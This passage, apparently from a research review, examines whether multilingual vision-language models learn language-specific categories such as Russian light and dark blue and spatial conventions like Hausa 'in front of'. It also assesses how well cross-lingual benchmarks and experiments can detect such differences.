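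Researchers could compare the English-only and non-English versions of MetaCLIP 2 by measuring the distances between shades of blue, or between kinds of container, in each vision encoder. Any difference might come from the photographs rather than the captions, but finding no difference would suggest that even replacing all the English captions has little effect on these category boundaries.

### How much the majority language weighs

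The earlier example of two blues can show how a mixture of languages affects a shared encoder. In that example, an English caption carried 0.20 bits of information about the shade and a Russian one 0.71. If captions in every language describe the same kinds of photographs, and no two languages share a caption, the information in the mixture is the weighted average

JSD(mixture) = Σ *w*ₗ JSDₗ

where *w*ₗ is the share of captions in language *l*. With 90% English and 10% Russian, this gives 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.71, or about 0.25 bits. But Russian is only one of many languages in the remaining 10% of a collection like SigLIP 2's. If it makes up 1% of the captions and all the others resemble English, the total is about 0.205 bits, hardly more than with English alone.

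The same reasoning applies to SigLIP 2, although its loss is different and is computed separately for each possible image-caption pair. The ideal score still depends on how much more likely the caption is for that image than for an average one.

This kind of average has a very different effect from the average in distillation. The Russian captions still give the encoder a reason to separate the two shades, and English captions that just use "blue" don't push them together. But an encoder has limited dimensions, and dropping a distinction that affects 1% of captions raises the training loss less than dropping most others. The majority language influences the shared features mainly through this competition for dimensions.

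When several languages make a similar distinction, their captions can reinforce it in the encoder. Italian, Greek and Lithuanian captions also separate light from dark blue, so together with Russian captions they give the encoder more training examples of that distinction. A distinction found in only one small language gets no reinforcement from other languages.

The weights may also vary from picture to picture. Photographs on Russian websites mostly have Russian captions, so an encoder that recognises such photographs can rule out most captions in other languages. In one test of identifying where a photograph comes from, given ten examples from each region, SigLIP 2 was 44.4% accurate, compared with 36.2% for its predecessor, which was trained mostly on English, although Google had also changed the training method. An encoder with this ability could in principle separate blues more sharply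 in typically Russian scenes than elsewhere, which a test with plain patches of colour would miss.

### When the same noun points to different places

Even when all the languages share one vision encoder, a noun and its translation can match different parts of a picture. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* examines this in both versions of XLM-R CLIP, using 210 driving scenes and 11 nouns, such as "car", "road" and "traffic light", in 13 languages. The researchers calculated how well each noun matched every small patch of a picture, marked the areas with the strongest matches, and measured how much these overlapped with the areas for the English noun. The overlap ranges from 0, when the areas have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical.

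| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with English, nine well-represented languages | 0.612 | 0.608 |
| Overlap with English, Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish | 0.498 | 0.465 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.143 |
| Highest similarity, relative to English (all languages) | 98% | 94% |

The highest similarity anywhere in the picture stayed close to the level for English, even though the matching areas differed. A Basque word for "road" could strongly match some part of a scene, but often not the part that "road" matched, so a program that checked only the strength of the match would miss the problem. The larger model did better in Arabic but worse in Basque and Luxembourgish, which the researchers attribute to a lack of training data in those two languages.

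When the languages with the least training data do worst, the simplest explanation is a weak text encoder. These gaps are not evidence that Basque speakers divide street scenes differently, because the nouns were chosen as translations of each other and the experiment treats them as having the same meaning.

English is the reference, so its overlap is 1 by definition. Nobody marked where the cars and roads were, so a disagreement doesn't show which language was wrong. Even languages such as French and German overlapped with English by only about 0.6 on average. Without a comparison between two English words for the same thing, such as "car" and "automobile", we can't tell how much of the difference is ordinary variation between phrases.

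The method could help researchers study categories if they chose words that are not equivalent across languages. In a picture of a light blue coat and a dark blue coat, they could check whether the Russian words *goluboy* and *siniy* match different coats while the English word "blue" matches both. This would test how the model matches words to images, but not how its vision encoder groups images without words.

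### Repairing the weaker languages

Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, found similar weaknesses in newer models and traced them to particular stages of the text encoder. They tested how often MetaCLIP 2 and SigLIP 2 found the right caption for 1,000 Crossmodal-3600 photographs. MetaCLIP 2 succeeded 78.1% of the time in six languages with plenty of training data, including English, Chinese and Korean, but 44.1% of the time in Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu. The figures for SigLIP 2 were 63.3% and 21.7%.

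One possible explanation was that each caption's embedding carries a marker of its language, which interferes with matching its content. A simple classifier could identify the language from the embedding more than 99% of the time, but when Han and colleagues removed this information, retrieval changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

Han and colleagues then looked at earlier stages of the text encoder. As a caption passes through the encoder's layers, its content is combined into one internal state at the end of the text, which becomes the embedding. Three layers before the end, they took this state from the English caption for a photograph and put it into the encoder as it processed the Swahili caption for the same photograph. MetaCLIP 2's retrieval success rate for Swahili rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, almost the same as for English captions (69.4%). Using the state from an unrelated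 English caption made retrieval far worse.

This shows that the vision encoder and the last layers of the text encoder can work well for these photographs once they receive a good summary of the content. It doesn't show that they can do so with a summary of the Swahili caption, since the replacement came from an English caption. A French state worked better than the English one, raising the Swahili score to 78.7%, and an average from the six better-represented languages raised it to 88.0%. Crossmodal-3600's captions were written natively in each language, so each may mention different things, and combining them adds information about the picture. Combining six English captions might also have helped.

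Han and colleagues also developed a fix that doesn't need a matching caption when the model is used. They translated a million English captions into the other ten languages, then retrained the first few layers of the text encoder to pull the embedding of each version of a caption towards the average of all 11. For the five weaker languages, success rose from 44.1% to 53.7% in MetaCLIP 2 and from 21.7% to 38.8% in SigLIP 2. They left the vision encoder unchanged and did not examine whether it contributed to the original gap.

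The repair replaces the English target with a shared one, but it still treats differences between translations as errors. Korean, for example, separates tight fit from loose fit, while English uses "in" both for a cassette in its case and for an apple in a bowl. If most of the 11 languages group these as English does, the training will pull the Korean captions towards that grouping. The model could then get better at retrieval in Korean but lose a distinction that Korean speakers make.

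## Can cross-lingual benchmarks detect a difference in categories?

The standard cross-lingual benchmarks can't show whether a model categorizes things as Russian speakers do or as English speakers do. Some have answer keys that treat an English word and its translation as the same category. Others come from native speakers but seldom include cases near the edge of a word's meaning. Linguists have picture sets that cover such cases, and researchers could use them to compare models with speakers of each language.

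A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers. The table describes six cross-lingual grounding benchmarks, which test in several languages whether a model connects words to the right things in a picture. Scores aren't comparable between rows, partly because random guessing gives 50% on MaRVL and 25% on CVQA.

| Benchmark | Size | Languages | Task | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
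| xGQA | 12,578 questions, 398 pictures | English and 7 others | Answer a question | 56% in English, 23% in the others (2021) |
| Babel-ImageNet | Up to 1,000 labels per language | 100, plus English | Choose the right label | 50.2% (MetaCLIP 2) |
| MultiInpaintCOCO | 953 pairs of pictures | English and 13 others | Match two captions to two similar pictures | 67.2% (Qwen 3 VL 8B, 2026) |
| MaRVL | 5,670 examples | 5 | Judge a statement about two pictures | 64.5%, translated into English (2021) |
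| CVQA | 10,374 questions, 5,239 pictures | 31 | Choose one of four answers | 57.4% (MetaCLIP 2) |
| Crossmodal-3600 | 3,600 pictures | 36 | Match captions to pictures | 59.7% (Clipstral, 2026) |

### Benchmarks translated from English

For *xGQA*, Pfeiffer, Geigle and colleagues (2021) hired students to translate English questions, which a program had generated from templates, into seven languages, including Russian, Korean and Chinese. The answers remain in English, as *Centurio* (2025) points out. In the original tests, a model given "Is it red or blue?" in Russian had to link a Russian colour word to an entry in a list of 1,853 English answers. Models trained on the task in English answered such questions well in English but badly in other languages. Pfeiffer and colleagues attribute this to a failure to make this link. Further training with Russian questions about only 48 pictures raised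 one model's accuracy in Russian from 24% to 42%, which also suggests that many of the errors came from language rather than vision.

For *Babel-ImageNet* (2023), Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš translated the names of ImageNet's categories using BabelNet, a multilingual network that links each category's WordNet entry to words in other languages. Using these links instead of translation software avoids confusion over words with several meanings, such as "walking stick", which in ImageNet is an insect. They removed categories for which they found no suitable word, leaving 885 in Chinese but only 35 in Xhosa.

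A wrong answer on Babel-ImageNet may mean that the model hasn't learned a word or has confused two similar objects. It can't show that a language groups the objects differently, because the benchmark groups pictures by English WordNet categories, and the other languages only supply names for those groups. Geigle and colleagues acknowledge that ImageNet's categories tend to centre on English-speaking cultures.

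*MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) uses pairs of pictures that differ in one detail. In one pair, a man feeds an elephant over a fence in the original photograph and a giraffe in the edited copy, and the captions differ only in the animal. A model must choose the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption. A CLIP-style model that gave random scores would get all four choices right for one pair in six.

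Native speakers corrected machine translations of the captions into 13 languages. Qwen 3 VL 8B got 72.3% of items completely right in English, 69.8% in Russian and 50.4% in Azerbaijani. Across models, a language's score correlated more strongly with the amount of web text in that language (average rank correlation 0.56) than with its similarity to English (0.46). Low scores therefore probably reflect a lack of training text more than unusual categories.

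Pairs of pictures that differ in one detail could be good tests of a category boundary, but the way they were selected made them less useful for this. Before translation, when all the captions were in English, Manea and colleagues removed pairs if the edit was too subtle to justify a different caption. Changing a coat from light to dark blue might not justify a new English caption, but in Russian it would require a different colour word.

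Another item has the opposite problem. Its captions contrast "small" with "tiny", and models often preferred the wrong English caption to the correct one in another language. Manea and colleagues observe that the difference between the two words is less clear in the other languages. The benchmark still counts these choices as mistakes, so the less clear distinction may account for some of the apparent bias towards English.

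### Why a translated question can't reveal a different boundary

Suppose a photograph shows a light blue car, the English question is "Is the car blue?" and the answer key says "yes". A Russian translator who works only from the English text must choose between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue). The table shows how two models would answer. The first has learned the Russian categories, while the second treats both words as translations of "blue".

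| Word in the Russian question | Model with Russian categories | Model with the English category | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| *goluboy* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *siniy* | No | Yes | Yes |

Both models get the point if the translation uses *goluboy*, but the model that has correctly learned Russian loses it if the translation uses *siniy*. Better translation removes this penalty but still gives that model no advantage. Asking about "light blue" in English wouldn't help much either, because a model could answer correctly by treating *goluboy* as a translation of "light blue".

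The Russian captions in MultiInpaintCOCO came from German ones, and German *blau*, like English "blue", covers both shades of blue that Russian distinguishes. Even if a few items did depend on the Russian distinction, their effect would probably be too small to detect in the overall score. With 953 items, the margin of error is about three percentage points, or 29 items, so a model could answer ten items differently because of its categories without a noticeable change in its score.

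### Benchmarks from native speakers

*Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) introduces MaRVL, a benchmark for which speakers of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin chose both the concepts and the pictures. Five speakers of each language suggested common things in their culture, and the researchers kept the most popular suggestions. About 21% of the final concepts were missing from the English WordNet, including dosa, a South Indian food, and oil wrestling, a Turkish sport. Writers then composed statements that were true of some pairs of pictures and false of others.

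Wrong answers on MaRVL can come from unfamiliar concepts as well as from language. Liu and colleagues tested these causes separately for Mandarin. When they translated the Mandarin statements into English by hand, models still scored about ten points lower than on a similar English benchmark, which suggests that the concepts and pictures were unfamiliar. When they translated part of the English benchmark into Mandarin, accuracy fell by 16 points, even though the concepts were the same.

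MaRVL can therefore detect missing concepts, but its method may remove disagreements about category boundaries. A second group of speakers judged every statement, and the original writer revised any that caused disagreement. After the revisions, new judges agreed with MaRVL's answers 96% of the time. A statement about a container that one speaker would call a bottle and another a jar would probably have been revised. Liu and colleagues make a similar criticism of ImageNet, whose creators discarded pictures when people disagreed about the label.

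CVQA (Romero, Lyu et al., 2024) also tests local knowledge. People familiar with each culture chose pictures, wrote questions about them in the local language, such as what a dish is called, and then translated the questions into English. Comparing scores on the two versions partly separates the effect of language from that of knowledge. LLaVA-1.5 scored 49.6% with the English questions and 35.5% with the local ones, while GPT-4o scored 75.4% and 74.3%. Most of GPT-4o's errors therefore had little to do with the language of the question. Multilingual training doesn't necessarily improve scores. In *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026), two small models scored about 48–50% on CVQA whether or not their training included languages other than English.

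The wrong options in CVQA are plausible but clearly incorrect, so the questions rarely test where one category ends and another begins. The dataset could still help separate the effects of language from those of culture, since it includes Spanish questions from Spain and Mexico, and questions from Indonesia in Indonesian and Javanese.

Crossmodal-3600 also uses native captions. *Clipstral* (2026) reports that matching them to the photographs gave an average score of 57.8% in English and 59.7% in the other 35 languages. Han and colleagues found that MetaCLIP 2 chose a correct caption for 69.4% of a subset of 1,000 photographs in English, 84.4% in French and 86.5% in German. The model had far more training in English, but the English captions in this collection are short and mention few details, so each is likely to fit more photographs. Retrieval scores depend partly on what writers choose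 to mention.

They also depend on the model. On the same photographs, SigLIP 2 scored 78.2% in French but only 33.7% in German. The German captions can't fully explain the low score, since MetaCLIP 2 did well with them. The newest models show similar differences on *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about information-rich images. Gemini-3.8-Flash and Kimi-K3 both average about 80.4% across languages, but the gap between their best and worst languages is 7.8 points for Gemini and 20.3 for Kimi.

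A model's score can also rise without any change in its vision. In *DiM³*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined the weights of a multilingual language model with those of the language model inside a vision-language model, leaving the vision encoder unchanged. This substantially improved performance on a group of multilingual tests that included xGQA, MaRVL and CVQA.

### A test of associations across languages

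In the benchmark paper *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (2026), Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues cite research on linguistic relativity, including Kay and Kempton's work with colour chips and the work on Russian blues. They argue that people's concepts persist when the language changes, and test whether a model's associations do too.

Each computer-generated picture shows two objects, such as a cyan cube and a yellow cone. A text in one language says that the cyan object contains item P and the yellow object contains item I. A question, sometimes in another language, asks which item the cone contains. The model has to see that the cone is yellow, then use the text to find the item in the yellow object.

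The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision model, and the researchers repeated part of it with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They measured accuracy and the margin, which is the average difference between the log-probabilities the model assigns to the right and wrong items.

| Text and question | LLaVA accuracy | LLaVA margin | Qwen accuracy | Qwen margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, English | 99.5% | 5.45 | 100% | 5.85 |
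| English, Arabic | 94.0% | 3.40 | 100% | 6.67 |
| Mandarin, Mandarin | 98.5% | 4.95 | 100% | 3.71 |
| Mandarin, Arabic | 90.0% | 2.80 | 100% | 4.85 |
| Arabic, Mandarin | 90.5% | 2.85 | 95.0% | 3.76 |

LLaVA did worse when the text and question were in distant languages. With pairs of related languages, such as Dutch and German or Italian and Spanish, its accuracy stayed at 98% or above. Chakraborty and colleagues also swapped the model's internal representations of the two objects at different layers. The swap had the greatest effect around layer 15 when the text and question shared a language and around layer 20 when they didn't, which suggests that connecting the two languages took extra processing.

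Even LLaVA's lowest margin favours the right item by about 16 to 1, although Chakraborty and colleagues describe its results as a "collapse". Qwen showed a different pattern. Its margin was higher with an English text and an Arabic question than with both in English, and was lowest when everything was in Mandarin. The results are therefore clearer evidence of a weakness in LLaVA than of a general property of vision-language models.

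They also provide little evidence about categories. The pictures use six colours, each with one fixed word per language. The Mandarin word for cyan, *qingse* (青色), can also describe some greens and blues. If a picture contained a cyan cube and a green cone, a Mandarin speaker might reasonably hesitate over which one the text meant. The benchmark would count that hesitation as a weaker association, because its scoring relies on the six colour categories being the same in every language.

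### Pictures that test boundaries

A good test of category boundaries needs many similar items, including borderline ones, and the names that speakers of each language give them. Picture-naming tests don't usually provide this. Kučerová and List (2025), in *Everybody Likes to Sleep*, compared 17 such tests covering 30 languages and found that only one concept, "bed", appeared in all of them. Even when tests share a concept, a picture of a typical bed can't show at what point speakers stop calling something a bed and start calling it a sofa.

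Semantic typology, the study of how word meanings differ across languages, has more suitable material. The World Color Survey has names for its color chips in 110 languages, but those languages are unwritten, so models have probably had little training in them. Testing Russian would require Russian speakers to name the same chips. Malt and Sloman's 60 containers are easier to use because speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese have already named and sorted them.

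The most widely used set of pictures for studying spatial categories is the Topological Relations Picture Series, which Melissa Bowerman and Eric Pederson created in 1992. Its 71 drawings each show one object in relation to another, such as a cup on a table or a ring on a finger. Many show borderline cases of words like "in" and "on". The set has few examples of other relations, so *Quantifying and extending the coverage of spatial categorization data sets* (Li, Carstensen and colleagues, 2026) added 42 drawings of relations such as "outside", "among" and "east of".

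They also proposed a way to measure how well a set *S* represents a larger collection of scenes, *U*:

Coverage(*S*) = (1/|*U*|) Σᵤ maxₛ sim(*s*, *u*)

The formula averages, over every scene *u* in the collection, the similarity between *u* and the scene *s* in the set that is most similar to it. The similarity of two scenes is the share of languages in which they have the same label. If a cup on a table and a stamp on a letter shared a label in 20 of 23 languages, their similarity would be 20/23, or about 0.87.

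For a collection of 220 scenes, the original drawings had a coverage of 0.914. Adding either of two earlier extensions raised this to 0.918, and adding the 42 new drawings raised it to 0.964. Part of the gain is automatic, because the new drawings are in the collection and match themselves perfectly. The labels also came from a model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the measure misses any distinction that Gemini does not make. A set could also have high coverage if it had one clear example of every relation but no borderline cases. A test of boundaries needs both variety and many scenes near the point where speakers switch words.

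### Scoring a model against speakers

Li and colleagues score a model's label in two ways. The binary score is 1 if at least one speaker gave the same label and 0 otherwise. The graded score is the proportion of speakers who gave that label. If ten of 13 speakers used one word for a scene and three used another, the words would have graded scores of 0.77 and 0.23, but both would have a binary score of 1. The graded score is better for studying boundaries because it shows whether a model chose the majority's label or a rare one.

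Matching labels one at a time can still reward translation, so researchers should also compare how the model and the speakers group the items. Li and colleagues compare whole languages with a measure called variation of information, which would work for models too. For two groupings, *A* and *B*, it is

VI(*A*, *B*) = *H*(*A*|*B*) + *H*(*B*|*A*)

*H*(*A*|*B*) is the average number of bits of information you still need to identify an item's group in *A* if you already know its group in *B*. Identical groupings have a distance of 0.

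If English speakers call 20 chips "blue" and Russian speakers divide them evenly between *goluboy* and *siniy*, the two groupings are 1 bit apart. A model answering in Russian that puts the boundary where Russian speakers do is 0 bits from the Russian grouping and 1 bit from the English one. If it misplaces a single chip, it is about 0.48 bits from the Russian grouping. Russian speakers disagree about where the boundary lies, so researchers should compare the model's distance with the usual distance between two speakers.

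A fair test would let the model name each item freely, since a list of options can suggest the category boundaries. It would compare the model's answers in each language with those of speakers of every language tested. Researchers could also translate English speakers' answers into Russian and score them the same way. If the model did no better than these translations on the chips or containers where the languages differ, there would be no evidence that it had learned the Russian boundary.

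Researchers also need to check that the model uses the pictures. When Li and colleagues removed the drawings and left only the names of the objects, Gemini's labels matched people's almost as well as before. A similar check for colour would be to replace every chip with the same grey one.

Even with these controls, the scores would measure a model's choice of words. Testing its vision encoder would still require comparing distances between image embeddings.

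## Does a model switch categories when it is asked in another language?

Changing the language of a question about a picture changes a vision-language model's vocabulary, but may not change its categories. In a 2024 test, GPT-4o followed the English convention for "in front of" and "left of" even when the question was in a language with a different convention. Other experiments show that the text a language model learned from affects its answers about pictures. Some of the apparent influence of English captions may therefore come from the English text that the language model learned from.

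In the usual design, the encoder's output is the same whatever language the question is in. Any switch of categories, such as from "blue" in English to *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue) in Russian, would therefore have to happen in the language model.

### Naming colours in ten languages

In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues showed plain squares of 957 colours to six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked for the name of each colour. They collected 100 answers per colour from each model. They then translated the instructions into nine other languages and listed the terms that all the models used in each language. The models shared 22 terms in Chinese, 21 in English and 13 in Spanish, but only nine in German, eight in Russian, seven each in Italian and Portuguese, and six each in French, Japanese and Korean.

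These numbers don't show how many colours the models distinguish in each language, because a term counts only if it appears in every model's answers. A single model with poor French can remove a common word from the French list. Neither the French list nor the German list has a word for green, although green was the colour the models mentioned most often in French.

Small differences in competence can greatly change the length of such a list. Suppose a language has 22 common colour terms and each of six models has a 95% chance of using any given term. The chance that all six use it is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the list should contain about 16 terms. If each model's chance is 80%, the list shrinks to about six terms. Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to training data, and note that adding models less proficient in a language shortens its list.

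The lists also can't show where the models divide blue. Even if all six models use both *goluboy* and *siniy*, they may switch between the two at different shades or use them almost interchangeably. The paper's table of the most frequent colours doesn't show this either, because it has a single entry for blue in Russian. The Italian list contains *azzurro* (light blue) but not *blu* (dark blue). It also lacks the ordinary words for red and green, so the absence of *blu* isn't evidence that the models have lost the Italian distinction.

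Comparing each model's answers in two languages would be more informative. In English, GLM-4.1V called a wide range of blues just "blue", while Qwen2.5 divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". If GLM-4.1V separated the same shades into *goluboy* and *siniy* in Russian, it would have switched lexical categories. Qwen2.5 would be a poorer test, because it already makes a similar distinction in English and might only be translating.

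Colour naming also varies between models within one language. More than 88% of the English answers from GLM-4.1V and MiniCPM-V 4.5 were among the 21 shared terms, compared with roughly half for Qwen2.5 and JanusPro. Naming also depends on the object. When Gomez-Villa and colleagues put the same 957 colours on computer-generated objects, Qwen2.5's share of common terms rose from 55% to 90%. InternVL3 added words such as "light" or "dark" in about 54% of its answers for sofas but only 6% for cubes. A difference between a model's English and Russian answers would therefore be hard to attribute to language unless the pictures were identical.

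Typical colours are again a poor test of category boundaries. In a separate English experiment with one-word answers, the models agreed with people on 83–100% of 111 vivid chips. They agreed with two mathematical models of human colour naming on only 64–83% of the full set of 330 chips.

To test how much the language model contributes, Gomez-Villa and colleagues also compared four versions of InternVL that had the same vision encoder and training method but language models of different sizes. The shared English terms made up 73% of answers with 1 billion parameters, 60% with 8 billion and 79% with 14 billion. "Brown" fell from 10% of answers in the smallest version to 3% in the 8-billion one. Models can therefore divide colours differently in their answers even when their encoders were trained on the same captions. But the changes didn't follow a steady trend with size, and the experiment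 didn't vary the prompt's language.

### In front of the ball, or behind it?

Spatial words can provide a clearer test than colours, because the conventions of two languages sometimes require opposite answers to the same question. To describe where something is, speakers need a frame of reference, a system for assigning directions.

A photograph shows a car from the side, with its front pointing left. A ball lies on the far side of the car, and a woman stands near the left edge of the picture, facing right. The ball is behind the car from the photographer's point of view, to the left of the car from the woman's, and to the right of it from the driver's. If the photographer is facing north, the ball is also north of the car.

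The photographer and the woman use a relative frame, which depends on an observer's position. The driver uses an intrinsic frame, based on the car's front and back. "North" belongs to an absolute frame, like the one Tzeltal speakers use when they locate things uphill or downhill.

A relative frame leaves speakers a further choice when the object has no front of its own. The table shows how speakers of three languages usually describe the position of a red ball relative to a blue ball next to it.

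| Where the red ball is, for the viewer | English | Tamil | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer than the blue ball | in front | in front | behind |
| Further away than the blue ball | behind | behind | in front |
| On the left | left | right | left |
| On the right | right | left | right |

Compared with English, Hausa swaps only front and behind, as in the earlier example of a ball and a tree. Tamil swaps only left and right, as if the blue ball were a person facing the viewer.

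Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, used computer-generated scenes like these to find out which convention models follow. They asked questions such as "Is the ball behind the car?" and recorded the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Under a given convention, this probability should be highest when the object is exactly in the named direction and lowest when it is exactly opposite. If the object is at an angle *θ* from the named direction, the expected value is

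*λ*(*θ*) = (cos *θ* + 1) / 2

This gives 1 at 0 degrees, 0.5 at 90 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees. The researchers rescaled the model's probabilities to run from 0 to 1 and calculated their typical distance from the expected values (the root mean square error). A smaller error means the model's answers fit the convention better.

Lee and colleagues first tested nine models in English. Six of them, including GPT-4o, fitted the English convention best, while the other three showed no clear preference. The researchers then translated the questions into 109 languages with Google's translation service and put them to GPT-4o. The table shows GPT-4o's errors, multiplied by 100, when they scored its answers by each language's convention.

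| Convention used for scoring | English questions | Tamil questions | Hausa questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.8 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Tamil | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| Hausa | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.0 |

GPT-4o's answers fitted the English convention best in all three languages. Hausa and English speakers agree about left and right, so the 12-point gap in the Hausa column comes entirely from questions about front and behind. Lee and colleagues conclude that English conventions may dominate those of other languages in multilingual models.

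But GPT-4o may have failed to follow the Tamil convention because it couldn't adopt another viewpoint in any language. When the researchers told the models in English to answer from the position of the woman or an object such as the car, all of them, including GPT-4o, did little better than chance. The Tamil convention for left and right requires a similar change of viewpoint. This explanation works less well for Hausa, whose speakers keep the viewer's own directions.

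The choice of pictures also weakens the comparison. For the multilingual test, Lee and colleagues used objects with clear fronts, such as cars, horses and chairs, although the three conventions differ most clearly for objects without a clear front. Hausa also allows the English interpretation, though speakers generally favour it less. A stronger test would use plain balls, questions written by native speakers, and those speakers' own answers for the same pictures.

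Lee and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Jürgen Bohnemeyer and others, in which speakers of Indigenous languages who were more proficient in Spanish were more likely to use the Spanish convention in their own language. A model trained mostly on English could similarly carry English conventions into other languages. Lee and colleagues suspect that machine-translated captions are a cause, but they tested only finished models, so they couldn't separate the influence of captions from that of other text. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

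### English text or Chinese text?

To separate these influences, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) built several versions of LLaVA in *See It from My Perspective*, all with the same CLIP vision encoder, which had learned from English captions. The language model was either Llama 2 or Baichuan 2, both with 7 billion parameters and trained on about two trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Llama 2's training text was about 90% English and only 0.13% Chinese, while Baichuan 2's was a balanced mixture of the two languages.

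The researchers then trained each language model to work with the encoder on about 750,000 pairs of images and text. The pairs were all in English, all in Chinese translation, or half in each language. They tested the models with English and Chinese prompts.

The tests covered three tasks. The models identified household objects in photographs from different countries, answered multiple-choice questions about photographs, and named the emotion that a work of art evokes. For the art, the researchers compared the models' answers with the emotions that English and Chinese speakers had chosen. They measured Western bias as a ratio:

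bias = (score on Western examples) / (score on East Asian examples)

A ratio of 1 means the model does equally well on both, and a ratio of 2 means it does twice as well on the Western examples. The table compares the two language models after image–text training in a single language. For objects and questions, it compares English-speaking countries with China.

| Task | Prompt | Llama 2 | Baichuan 2 | *p*-value of the difference |
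|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying objects | English | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.143 |
| Identifying objects | Chinese | 1.15 | 1.19 | 0.274 |
| Answering questions | English | 1.48 | 1.45 | 0.696 |
| Answering questions | Chinese | 1.50 | 1.17 | 0.044 |
| Emotions in art | English | 2.20 | 1.98 | below 0.001 |
| Emotions in art | Chinese | 1.82 | 1.16 | below 0.001 |

With Chinese prompts, the model that had learned from more Chinese text was much less biased on questions and art. With English prompts, the only reliable improvement was on art, where the score on Chinese speakers' choices rose slightly, from 0.133 to 0.147, and the score on English speakers' choices stayed at 0.29.

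Ananthram and colleagues also looked separately at art that speakers of one language found positive and speakers of the other found negative. With English prompts, Baichuan 2 reduced the ratio for these works from 3.45 to 2.71. They describe this reduction as significant, but its *p*-value is 0.081, above their threshold of 0.05.

The benefit under English prompts also depended on the language of the image–text training. When that training was half English and half Chinese, the ratio for art with English prompts was 3.39 for Baichuan 2 and 2.65 for Llama 2, so Baichuan 2 was more biased despite being trained on more Chinese text. Training on more Chinese text can reduce Western bias under English prompts, but the reduction is small and doesn't occur in every version.

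The models trained in two languages provide the best evidence about switching, because researchers can change the prompt language while keeping the model the same. The researchers appear to have prompted each model trained in one language only in that language, so those results can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the training.

For the model with Baichuan 2 and bilingual training, changing the prompts from English to Chinese lowered the ratio for art from 3.39 to 1.18. Its score rose from 0.065 to 0.227 on Chinese speakers' choices and from 0.219 to 0.267 on English speakers' choices. The model therefore matched both groups' emotional responses better in Chinese, rather than simply switching from one group's to the other's. On questions about photographs, its score rose from 0.383 to 0.434 for pictures from China but fell from 0.565 to 0.519 for Western pictures.

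Chinese prompts don't help every model. Among five models from other developers, switching from English to Chinese lowered the ratio in only 15 of 30 comparisons.

Ananthram and colleagues found a possible reason for the difference between the two language models. They had each model process art that the two groups of speakers disagreed about, and matched its internal states to the most similar words. When Llama 2 answered in Chinese, its final states matched 51,387 English words and 135 Chinese ones. Baichuan 2's matched 22,363 English words and 12,905 Chinese ones. Llama 2 may have been drawing mainly on associations from English text and expressing them in Chinese. But its vocabulary has 32,000 items, compared with Baichuan 2's 125,000, so it may also have had fewer Chinese words to match.

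### What the choice of text can and can't explain

These results suggest that the ordinary text used to train language models may contribute to the bias, along with captions. Since every version had the same encoder, differences between the answers of Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 must have arisen in the language model or in the connector that joins it to the encoder. Researchers who tested only the Llama 2 version might have blamed all of its Western bias on CLIP's English captions, but using a different language model removed some of it.

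Ordinary text can also supply knowledge that captions lack. A caption might identify a fried breakfast food as *youtiao*, while other texts explain what it is made of, when people eat it and what it resembles. A model with that knowledge can answer more questions about a photograph of *youtiao* even if its encoder hasn't improved. But this is knowledge about a category, so better answers don't show that the model has moved a category boundary.

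The language mix may not explain the whole difference between Llama 2 and Baichuan 2. Their developers also used different texts within each language and trained the models differently to follow instructions. A cleaner comparison would use versions of one language model that differed only in the proportions of English and Chinese in their training text.

The experiment cannot rule out the encoder as a source of bias, because Ananthram and colleagues never changed it. If training on English captions had led CLIP to discard a visual difference that Chinese speakers name, neither language model would have received that information, and comparing the two would not have revealed the cause. Some Western bias remained in all three tasks when Baichuan 2 was prompted in Chinese. This could have come from the encoder, the language model, or differences in how hard the Western and East Asian examples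 were.

Researchers would need at least four models to measure the effects of both the caption language and the language model's training text. They could take two encoders, one trained on English captions and one on Chinese captions for the same photographs, and pair each with two language models, one trained mostly on English text and one on a more balanced mixture. Comparing encoders with the same language model would show the effect of captions, and comparing language models with the same encoder would show the effect of text.

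### Categories that no picture taught

A language model can contribute a category that its visual training never included. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) connected language models to DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, and trained only the connector between them. During this training, the models answered questions about specific things, such as "Is there a koala in this image?", but never about broader categories such as "animal". The researchers then asked the models about 53 broader categories in new photographs.

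The researchers scored the answers with macro F1, which penalizes both missed categories and false alarms and runs here from 0 to 100. A version with Qwen3-8B scored 78.4, compared with 39.2 for always giving the more common answer. With smaller language models, they tested whether this ability depended on text by replacing the learned representations with random ones, and performance fell close to chance. Using SigLIP, an encoder trained with captions, made no significant difference.

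It mattered that DINOv2 already placed many members of a category close together. Xu and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong names for the pictures. When they swapped names only within a category, so that a picture of a penguin might be called a crow, the score for broader categories was 79.8, about the same as before. The score fell to 50.0 when they swapped names across categories, so that "crow" might mean a kayak and "cardinal" a plate of hummus. The language model still had text linking crows and cardinals to birds, but the pictures given those names no longer had much in common.

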